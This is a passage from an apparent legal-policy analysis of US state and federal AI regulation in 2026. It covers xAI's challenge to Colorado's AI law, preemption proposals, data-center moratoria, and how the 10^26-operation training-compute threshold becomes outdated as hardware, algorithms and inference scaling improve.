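xAI made a broader claim in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, explains that xAI accused the state of forcing it to change the training and answers of its model, Grok, to fit Colorado's positions on contested subjects.

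The U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, relying on equal protection. It argued that the law compelled developers to discriminate and also allowed discrimination meant to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

Colorado's legislature rewrote the law before the court ruled on it. All three parties had asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the law might change, and a magistrate judge agreed in late April. The order protected xAI from penalties for alleged violations up to 14 days after any ruling on a preliminary injunction, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the attorney general must write rules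 before then. Under the April order, xAI was to file an amended complaint or a new request for an injunction within 28 days of a new law or new rules, HR Dive (2026) reported.

The pause gave xAI much of what it wanted without a ruling on whether training is speech. A compute rule would be easier to defend than Colorado's original law, whose duty to prevent discriminatory results affects what a model tells its users. A threshold of 10^26 operations does not require a developer to change any answer. However, if a court accepted that developing a model is an expressive act, challengers could use that ruling against a cap on training too.

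### Rules that reach training in other states

xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating work done entirely outside the state. The company is incorporated in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no offices in Colorado. This claim relies on the dormant commerce clause, a limit that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or place an excessive burden on trade between states, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

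The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all pork sold in California came from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. The Court upheld the ban, which treated California farmers the same as those elsewhere, and rejected the argument that a state law is invalid just because it has large practical effects in other states.

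SB 53 and the RAISE Act should benefit from this ruling, because a developer in Texas has the same duties as one in California or New York. New York's exemption may be a weakness because it covers only colleges and universities in the state. A university elsewhere could call that discrimination, although few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Extending the exemption to all accredited universities would remove the problem.

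A state cap on training would be riskier. *Ross* concerned products sold in California. If New York barred a Texas company from training a model in Texas that the company never offered to New Yorkers, it would be regulating conduct with no connection to its own market. A safer rule would bar the company from offering the model in New York.

Even a sales rule could fail if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded its local benefits. Most of the justices in *Ross* accepted that courts can still strike down some laws on this ground. A pork producer can keep a separate supply of meat for California, but a developer would find it harder to offer a separate model in New York, because a model that stayed below the state's cap would need its own training run. The developer could leave New York instead, but would lose its customers there. The existing disclosure laws impose a much smaller burden.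 A developer can meet both the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines for reporting incidents by sending every report within 72 hours.

### Vagueness and the value of a number

Courts are fairly lenient about vague wording in business regulations, but they expect more precision from laws that affect speech. A developer that argues that training a model is speech can therefore also argue that the rule must be worded more clearly.

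A numerical threshold helps the defense because a developer can estimate its total in advance, and two officials with the same records should reach similar answers. Colorado's law, by contrast, drew a complaint from xAI that it did not define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" clearly enough and left too much to the attorney general.

Bernal's decision on AB 2013 suggests that a law can survive a vagueness challenge without a numerical threshold. xAI said it did not know what "dataset" meant, but Bernal noted that the company used the word easily in its own complaint. He also found that a list of topics can be clear enough even if it is not exhaustive. His ruling was preliminary, and xAI can try again with more evidence about how the industry uses these terms.

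SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations can still leave doubt about which operations count. A developer that passes it only if the computation used to generate its private synthetic data counts would have a much better vagueness claim than one that used 5 × 10^26 operations for pre-training alone. Courts generally do not let a company that a law clearly covers argue that the law is vague as applied to others. A drafter could protect developers near the threshold by listing what counts and by barring penalties for a documented, good-faith estimate within a stated margin of error, such as the EU's 30 percent.

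Courts applying rational basis review usually reject the objection that a precise threshold is arbitrary. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations is hardly safer than one trained with just over, but legislatures have to draw the line somewhere, and courts do not require them to prove that they chose the best place.

### Thresholds set by an agency

An agency that sets the threshold has more to prove than a legislature does, because a challenger can argue that the agency lacked the authority to choose the number or failed to explain its choice.

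A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts also require clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models.

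President Biden's 2023 executive order shows the risk of regulating training compute under a law that does not mention it. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report large training runs. President Trump revoked it before any court had tested that use of the act. A cap on training under the same law would have been much harder to defend than a reporting duty. A new statute should therefore expressly authorize the agency to set a compute threshold, and state the threshold's purpose and its consequences for developers above it.

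The agency must also give good reasons. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a court can set aside a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Suppose Congress told an agency to cover models that pose a catastrophic risk, and the agency set the threshold at 10^25 operations. That would cover 33 models on Epoch AI's list, instead of the two above 10^26. The agency would need to explain why it thought the other 31 were dangerous enough to include. It would also have to respond to significant objections, such as evidence that some models with less training compute are more capable.

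A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones before the rule takes effect. Mark and Scher consider these steps the largest legal obstacle to an approval system, because AI may advance faster than the agency can write its rules.

The threshold may also remain open to challenge for years. The Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the usual six-year limit for suing over a federal rule starts when the rule injures the challenger. A company founded in 2034 could therefore challenge a threshold that an agency set in 2027. Congress can prevent this by setting a shorter deadline that runs from the rule's publication.

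SB 53 avoids most of these problems because the legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into the statute. In its annual review, California's Department of Technology can recommend a different number but cannot adopt one.

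## When federal law or the bill's purpose decides the case

Even a state rule that violates no one's constitutional rights fails if federal law preempts (overrides) it. Congress can preempt state and local rules by saying so in a statute, by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room (called "occupying the field"), or by passing a law that conflicts with the state's. Laws conflict when a company cannot obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. In the past year the White House and members of Congress have proposed preempting state rules on AI development while mostly leaving the siting of data centers to the states. A training-compute rule is therefore at greater risk of preemption than a facility rule.

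### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, directing two White House advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with the administration's policy. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) bars their draft from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms." The order therefore spares state data-center laws, though the exception leaves room for general federal permitting reforms that also help data centers.

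California could try to bring SB 53 under the same exemption, since the law's threshold is an amount of compute. The argument is weak because "AI compute" most naturally means hardware when it appears beside "data center infrastructure". Other parts of the order target laws like SB 53. The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

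The exemption limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress. The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws that conflict with its policy of American AI "dominance," and it does not bar the task force from suing over a data-center moratorium. The government would still need a legal ground for the suit, because an executive order alone cannot preempt a state law.

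The administration has carried out only part of the order. The task force started work in January 2026, but by May the Commerce and FCC steps had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The FCC's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes its list. Brenner (2026), in *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, notes that the Justice Department's first known move against a state AI law under the order was to join xAI's suit in Colorado. The department relied there on equal protection rather than preemption.

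In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal consumer law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory would not help much in challenging a training-compute rule, because the order asked the FTC about laws that make models alter truthful answers, and a compute threshold does not do that.

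Under the order, states could also lose some federal broadband money if Commerce considers their AI laws onerous. This puts pressure on states but does not preempt their laws, because a state that loses the money can still keep its law.

### What Congress has proposed

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of rule most clearly. It recommends that Congress leave alone state zoning laws that determine "the placement of AI infrastructure" but bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls inherently interstate. These recommendations have no legal force. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the framework gives Congress little guidance on which state rules should survive.

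In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models," according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. It would not preempt laws of general applicability, common-law claims or rules on the use or deployment of AI.

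The draft would put federal rules in place of much of the state law it displaced. Large developers, again those with more than $500 million in revenue, would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, as in California. Licensed auditors would check their compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, while California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. States could not add duties of their own, such as a cap on training.

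The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its narrower preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption," which would let stricter state laws survive.

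The table applies these proposals to five kinds of state or local rule, assuming Congress enacted each as described.

| State or local rule | White House framework | June House draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town zoning ban on data centers | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Statewide permit pause for all large data centers | Probably survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
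| Statewide halt on AI data centers only | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Disclosure law like SB 53 | Preempted | Preempted | Probably preempted | Survives where stricter |
| Cap on training compute | Preempted | Preempted | May survive | Probably survives |

The framework protects zoning laws about placement, but a statewide pause on environmental permits is not a zoning law and is not really about placement. New York could answer that the framework objects only to laws that regulate AI, and that Executive Order 62 is not limited to AI. A state that copied the at-scale test in S. 4214 would have more trouble, because that test applies to sites where a company develops or runs AI models. A developer could describe the state's law as "specifically targeting" development.

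The FRONTIER Act might also override a state's mild disclosure law but leave a much harsher cap on training in place, because a cap falls outside the Act's three listed areas. A developer would then argue that the cap conflicts with a federal law that lets companies train large models if they manage the risks. If Congress wants to prevent state caps, it should name them explicitly in the text.

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

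No federal statute preempts either kind of rule because it regulates AI. The state compute laws therefore stand for now.

Obernolte still hopes to pass the summer legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That leaves about four weeks. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier, broader preemption proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), so a quick vote would be surprising.

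According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may go ahead with a new version without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which is four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed in both chambers to override a veto. A law that preserves stricter state rules would therefore need some Republican support and probably the president's signature.

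Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that companies need one national standard because state requirements can conflict (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His examples came from online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do so. The argument is weaker for training-compute rules, because California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a frontier model and a developer can comply with all three laws at once. It would be stronger if states adopted different thresholds or caps.

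Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected on the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia plans to reintroduce a state bill that would require safety protocols and incident reports, and the June draft would probably have blocked it. After the three years, states could probably enforce their old laws without passing them again, because preemption makes a state law unenforceable but doesn't repeal it.

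### Federal land and the electric grid

None of these proposals would override local data-center bans, which are popular. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that in November about 80 percent of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban on data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. The developer of a 250-megawatt project there has sued on the basis of permits it already holds, not federal preemption.

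The administration can avoid some local bans by offering federal land. In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71 percent of voters rejected data centers on a large area of city land. KVNF's opinion piece *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Land Management had already approved one on federal land nearby, treating it as a change to a planned solar farm that needed no new environmental review. An appeals board at the Interior Department halted the approval in September, and the case went back to the bureau for further review in October.

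A state has more power than a city over a data center on federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that federal law prevents states from planning the use of federal land, but let California require an environmental permit for a mine in a national forest. So a pause on environmental permits, like New York's, would have a better chance of stopping the data center than a zoning ban.

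The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, has also claimed some authority over large data centers. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large customers. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains that FERC claims exclusive power over the terms of interstate transmission service for these customers, the studies required before service begins, and the cost of transmission network upgrades. States keep control of retail electricity sales, siting and construction.

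FERC (2026) suggested defining a large customer as one with a peak load of 50 megawatts or more, the same threshold as New York's order. FERC's order to New York's grid operator calls for studies to take no more than 60 to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs New York Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff* (2026). The federal and state rules can operate together. The operator could finish its study of a 60-megawatt data center on time while the state still refused to process the building's permits.

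A state moratorium would be harder to defend if it barred the grid operator from studying data centers' requests to connect, since FERC claims exclusive authority over that subject. A state can avoid the problem by halting construction or retail service instead. Texas's main grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, so Governor Abbott could pause grid connections with less risk of conflict with federal law.

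FERC has not settled how far its authority extends. In the New York order, it declined to decide whether it has jurisdiction over other aspects of adding large customers to the grid. In October it rejected most of a plan by PJM, the largest regional grid operator, partly because the plan would have intruded on the states' authority by cutting power to large customers that had not arranged new generation (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other operators filed new proposals in November. Energy analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) said FERC's approach protects it for now from lawsuits over its authority.

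### Three cases about nuclear power

A state's reason for passing a law usually matters little if the state has the power to pass it. Nuclear power is an exception, because the federal government has occupied the field of nuclear safety while states still decide whether they need a power plant and can afford it. A state can therefore refuse a reactor because it is unneeded or too expensive, but not because the state considers it unsafe.

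In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven method for permanently disposing of their waste. Two utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court said that federal law would preempt a moratorium based on safety. But California argued that without a disposal site, reactors might run out of storage space and have to shut down, leaving customers with unpredictable costs. The Court accepted this "avowed economic purpose" and upheld the law. It was reluctant to look for a hidden motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and the state could have stopped new reactors on economic grounds anyway. Two justices would have let states ban reactors even for safety reasons.

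Vermont was less successful. It passed laws that gave its legislature a veto over the continued operation of the Vermont Yankee reactor, which federal regulators had licensed for another 20 years. The stated reasons included the need for power, economics and the environmental effects of storing waste. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that federal law preempted two of Vermont's laws. The court did not believe the stated reasons because legislators had repeatedly raised radiological safety in hearings, and had discussed finding another word for it because they knew that federal law controlled the subject.

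The third case concerned Virginia's ban on uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit argued that the state's real worry was radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which federal law regulates. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 6 to 3 in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). In the lead opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch declined to search for the legislature's motives, which he considered hard to discover and a poor basis for striking down a law. Only two other justices joined his opinion. Three more agreed that the ban was valid because federal law does not regulate mining on private land, but did not join his broader criticism of inquiries into motive. The dissenters would have let the company argue that the ban was an indirect attempt to regulate nuclear safety.

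*Virginia Uranium* therefore did not overrule either earlier case. Motive probably still matters when a state regulates something close to the core of a federal field, such as a reactor, but much less when the state regulates an earlier step that Congress left to the states.

### A moratorium whose sponsors talk about AI safety

Suppose a state halts new data centers above 20 megawatts. The bill's findings concern water and electricity, but its sponsor says in the final debate that the aim is to slow the development of superintelligence. A developer cites *Entergy* and argues that the findings are a pretext.

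The argument fails under present law because *Entergy* depended on Congress having reserved nuclear safety regulation to the federal government, and Congress has not done the same for AI safety. A state may currently regulate AI safety openly, as California did in SB 53. The sponsor's speech could still matter to a free-speech claim, but it could not be grounds for preempting the moratorium.

If Congress passed a law like the June draft, the developer would have a better argument but would probably still lose. The federal law would regulate the companies that develop models and leave siting alone. A data center would then resemble the mine in *Virginia Uranium*, an earlier step in a process whose later steps the federal government controls. Under that case, the sponsor's motive would probably not matter. Courts are also slow to infer that Congress occupied a whole field when the statute expressly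 lists what it preempts. The main uncertainty is the word "targeting," which a court could read as referring to what the state law regulates or to why the state passed it. Congress could remove the doubt by preempting laws that "regulate" model development.

A bill's purpose would matter most if a federal agency began to license AI data centers for safety. A licensed data center would then resemble Vermont's reactor, and a state that refused it over AI safety would be second-guessing the federal license. New York would be especially vulnerable to a legal challenge, because *Entergy* binds the federal courts there. Its legislature could still refuse a data center because of water, noise or electricity costs, if the record supported those reasons.

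Careful findings would help but might not be enough, since Vermont's statute had also listed permissible reasons. A court would probably also ask whether the bill's provisions fit its stated purpose. A water bill looks like an AI bill if it blocks every building that contains AI chips, regardless of how much water the site uses. New York's Executive Order 62 would do well on this test because its pause depends on an environmental study and covers data centers of every kind. A state version of S. 4214 that kept the findings about human extinction would do badly.

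Speeches about AI safety may win a moratorium's sponsors the support of voters who worry about superintelligence, but the speeches could become evidence against the law if Congress later acts. A legislature concerned about both data centers and AI models could pass a separate bill on each, so that a court could strike down the bill on models without questioning the purpose of the bill on data centers.

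Congress could also forbid a particular reason for refusing a data center without taking over siting. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 did this for cell towers. Local governments kept their zoning power, but they may not refuse a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. A similar clause for data centers would let a town refuse one because of noise but not because of the AI models inside.

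### State "right to compute" laws

Some state laws limit how the state's own agencies and local governments can restrict computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) was the first. Under the Act, government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act defines those resources broadly enough to include hardware, software, algorithms and infrastructure. Its test is close to strict scrutiny, and a challenger does not have to show that training a model is speech.

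The law could make both siting rules and compute rules harder to defend. A Montana county that halted data-center construction would need more than a plausible concern about the grid to justify the halt. The county could argue that people remain free to use the computers they already have, but the definition's reference to infrastructure weakens that argument. The law lists preventing or abating nuisances from physical data centers as a compelling interest. A limit on noise at the property line would therefore be much easier to defend than a one-year halt on every new data center, because it addresses the nuisance and still lets the data center open.

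A cap on training compute would directly restrict the use of computational resources. The list of compelling interests in Montana's act omits catastrophic risk but is not exhaustive, so a state agency could argue that preventing mass casualties qualifies. The agency would then have to show that a cap was necessary and that testing or security rules would not be enough. A disclosure law like SB 53 would be safer from legal challenge, because a developer that publishes a safety framework can still train any model it likes. Montana's act also requires a risk-management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, which suggests that legislators accepted some paperwork duties.

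Montana's act mainly limits agencies, cities and counties. The legislature can still pass a moratorium or a cap and exempt it from the act in the same bill. New Hampshire legislators have proposed a constitutional amendment, which would bind the legislature too. Ohio legislators have proposed a statute similar to Montana's, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills, offers a version for other states.

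No state law of this kind can block a federal rule. If Congress passed S. 4214 or a national cap on training, the law would apply in Montana too.

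## Keeping the number current

A threshold that courts uphold can still go out of date. Each year developers get more computing from a megawatt and more capability from an operation, so 20 megawatts or 10^26 operations can produce a more capable model than when the legislature chose the number.

### What 20 megawatts can train

Leading AI chips do roughly 40 percent more computing per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch also gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, or only 29 percent a year. The higher rate matches Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found a doubling every two years. Over three years, computing per watt would grow to 2.2 times its starting level at the lower rate and 2.7 times at the higher.

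Under the earlier assumptions for Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, a 20-megawatt site can complete about 1.8 × 10^27 operations in a year. With chips three years newer, it could complete between 3.8 × 10^27 and 4.8 × 10^27, and a run of 10^26 operations would take 8 to 10 days instead of 21. The gains may slow, because some came from storing numbers in fewer bits. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch sees little room to go lower.

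If the limit is meant to restrain AI, a legislature would have to cut it from 20 megawatts to between 7 and 9 over those three years to hold the site's computing power constant. A bill about the electric grid needs no such cut, since a 20-megawatt building puts the same load on the grid whatever chips it contains.

The number may go out of date faster for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, though these are worldwide totals, not figures per watt. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* advertises up to 50 times more inference per megawatt from the chip generation after the H100, but this is a vendor's best case, on one model.

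A fixed megawatt limit catches more of the largest projects as they grow. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

### Rising budgets push models over the line

The computing used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Each year, developers spend about 3.5 times as much on training as the year before, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance.

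A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a central forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The range for 2030 runs from 61, if investment stalls, to 528. These forecasts count a model and its later variants as one, so a regulator that handled each variant separately would have more work.

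Growth in training compute could slow soon. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On that trend, developers would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Unless they compensated with more chips, annual growth in compute would then fall from 5 times to about 3.6 times.

### Better algorithms let models slip under it

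Better algorithms and training data also keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold reduction each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest of the four figures is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk from AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the reduction might be 60-fold.

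The table applies each rate for three years to a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in operations needed | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 times | 5 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 5 × 10^23 |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | 10 times | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 5 × 10^20 |

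Projecting the highest rate three years ahead implies that a single H100 could train the model in about two weeks, which is a good reason not to project it that far. Ho explains that the estimates differ so much because developers rarely disclose their training compute, benchmarks become too easy before anyone can use them to measure a long trend, and some calculations wrongly assume that every developer has equally good methods. One critic thinks that last assumption could have made an estimate Ho worked on up to nine times too fast.

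There is also evidence that small developers benefit less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) repeated the past decade's main improvements in small experiments. At about 10^15 operations, the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, compared with a published estimate of 22,000 for the decade. The biggest improvement, the switch to the Transformer design behind today's language models, reduces compute by a larger factor as runs get larger. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to runs of 10^26.

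*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers more support for compute thresholds. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to larger training runs. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements shared across the industry reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5. But the paper also found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. At that extreme, one company could do with 1.6 × 10^24 operations what takes another 10^26.

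The two trends would move the threshold in opposite directions. A law about the most advanced models of the day would have to raise it fivefold a year, from 10^26 to about 1.25 × 10^28 after three years. A law about models that can cause a particular harm would have to lower it over the same three years, to 5 × 10^24 on the slowest estimate in the table and 10^23 on Ho's. SB 53 has elements of both, because it regulates "frontier" models, which suggests a standard that changes as models advance, but defines catastrophic risk by fixed numbers of deaths and dollars.

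A drafter has to decide whether lowering the threshold or raising it takes priority. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold must fall if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it, and warns that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train such a model. The case for raising the threshold is that regulators learn from experience. If models trained with 10^26 operations have been in wide use for years without serious harm, regulators have less reason to spend staff time on new models of that size.

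### Capability that the count misses

A deeper objection is that counting only the compute used in initial training leaves out two ways developers now improve models. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason at length before answering, and inference scaling uses more compute for each answer.

The evidence for both is strong. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from later training alone. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning as an improvement as large as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks.

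The three states and the EU count the operations used in reinforcement learning, which weakens the objection about reinforcement learning against current laws. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worried that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute" would have to be read very broadly to cover reasoning models. The Commission's guidelines later made clear that reinforcement learning counts. But counting these operations does not make training compute a good measure of capability. GPT-5, for instance, outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

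None of the four laws counts the computing that users' questions require. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

- Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Using ten times more computing per answer improves performance about as much as using five times more in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual computing per answer would perform like one trained with about 10^27, but its training compute would still be a hundred times below the states' threshold.

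Ord also notes that extra inference helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and that many methods stop improving after a point. Extra inference is also expensive, so fewer people can use the model at full strength, but that protection is temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord that the cost of a given capability falls quickly, and Epoch AI has measured costs falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. At those rates, a 10,000-fold cost increase would disappear in somewhere between about 16 months and a little over four years.

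Some writers conclude that the size of training runs no longer matters. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* argues that growth in pre-training stalled around late 2024. Epoch's long-run figure of fivefold growth, updated in November 2026, does not show a lasting stall, although it is an average since 2020 and could hide a pause. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed its pre-training problems.

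A legislature could count inference compute toward the threshold, but the same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, for example 10^24 operations, for models whose later training lets them make use of a lot of inference. A developer would know before release whether its model exceeded the threshold, though the law would have to define that kind of training.

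### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this but say that critics expect too much of the number. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI call compute "an excellent initial filter" and recommend testing the models that pass it for dangerous capabilities. They add that with the same amount of inference, a model with more training still tends to do better. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) is more critical but similarly concludes that a threshold is useful for screening models and cannot regulate what happens after training.

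This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a later test can release them, but it does not answer the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous ones, since nobody is required to test models below the line. The threshold therefore has to be low, and regulators need the power to designate models below it, as in the EU. The states set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's, with no power to designate smaller models and no official second test, so in practice the threshold alone determines which models their laws cover.

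A legislature can also set different thresholds for different dangers. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, explains that the U.S. Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the threshold is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The paper also warns that a developer might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation and release a less reliable model.

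### Whether a facility rule handles inference better

Because a facility rule also covers inference sites, S. 4214 would limit the growth of all AI computing in the United States, including the extra computing that makes a small model perform like a large one.

But the rule limits total computing, not how it is used. The Sanders bill would not apply if a company gave one dangerous task 10,000 times the usual computing in an existing building. Ord notes that inference is also much easier than training to divide among distant sites, because answers do not depend on one another. An operator could spread it across many buildings below 20 megawatts, which the bill might cover only through its undefined at-scale test.

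As algorithms improve, a fixed megawatt limit also allows more capable models. If the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year and chips improve at the rates above, a 20-megawatt site in late 2029 could train a model that today would need 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts to train in the same time. A facility rule therefore slows the overall growth of inference better than a compute rule does, but it is less effective at identifying the models that make inference dangerous.

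### Ways to revise the number

Someone has to revise a safety threshold, and legislatures can choose who does it. The table assumes that the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year.

| Method | Likely delay | Growth in the largest runs meanwhile | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | 6 to 12 months | 2 to 5 times | A suit to annul the change |
| California's review, then a bill | About a year after the recommendation | 5 times | Low |
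| New legislation without a review | A year or more | 5 times or more | Low |
| Rule by an American agency | A year or more, plus lawsuits | 5 times or more | Claims that the agency lacked authority or good reasons |
| Automatic formula | None | None | Vagueness, or improper delegation to a private body |

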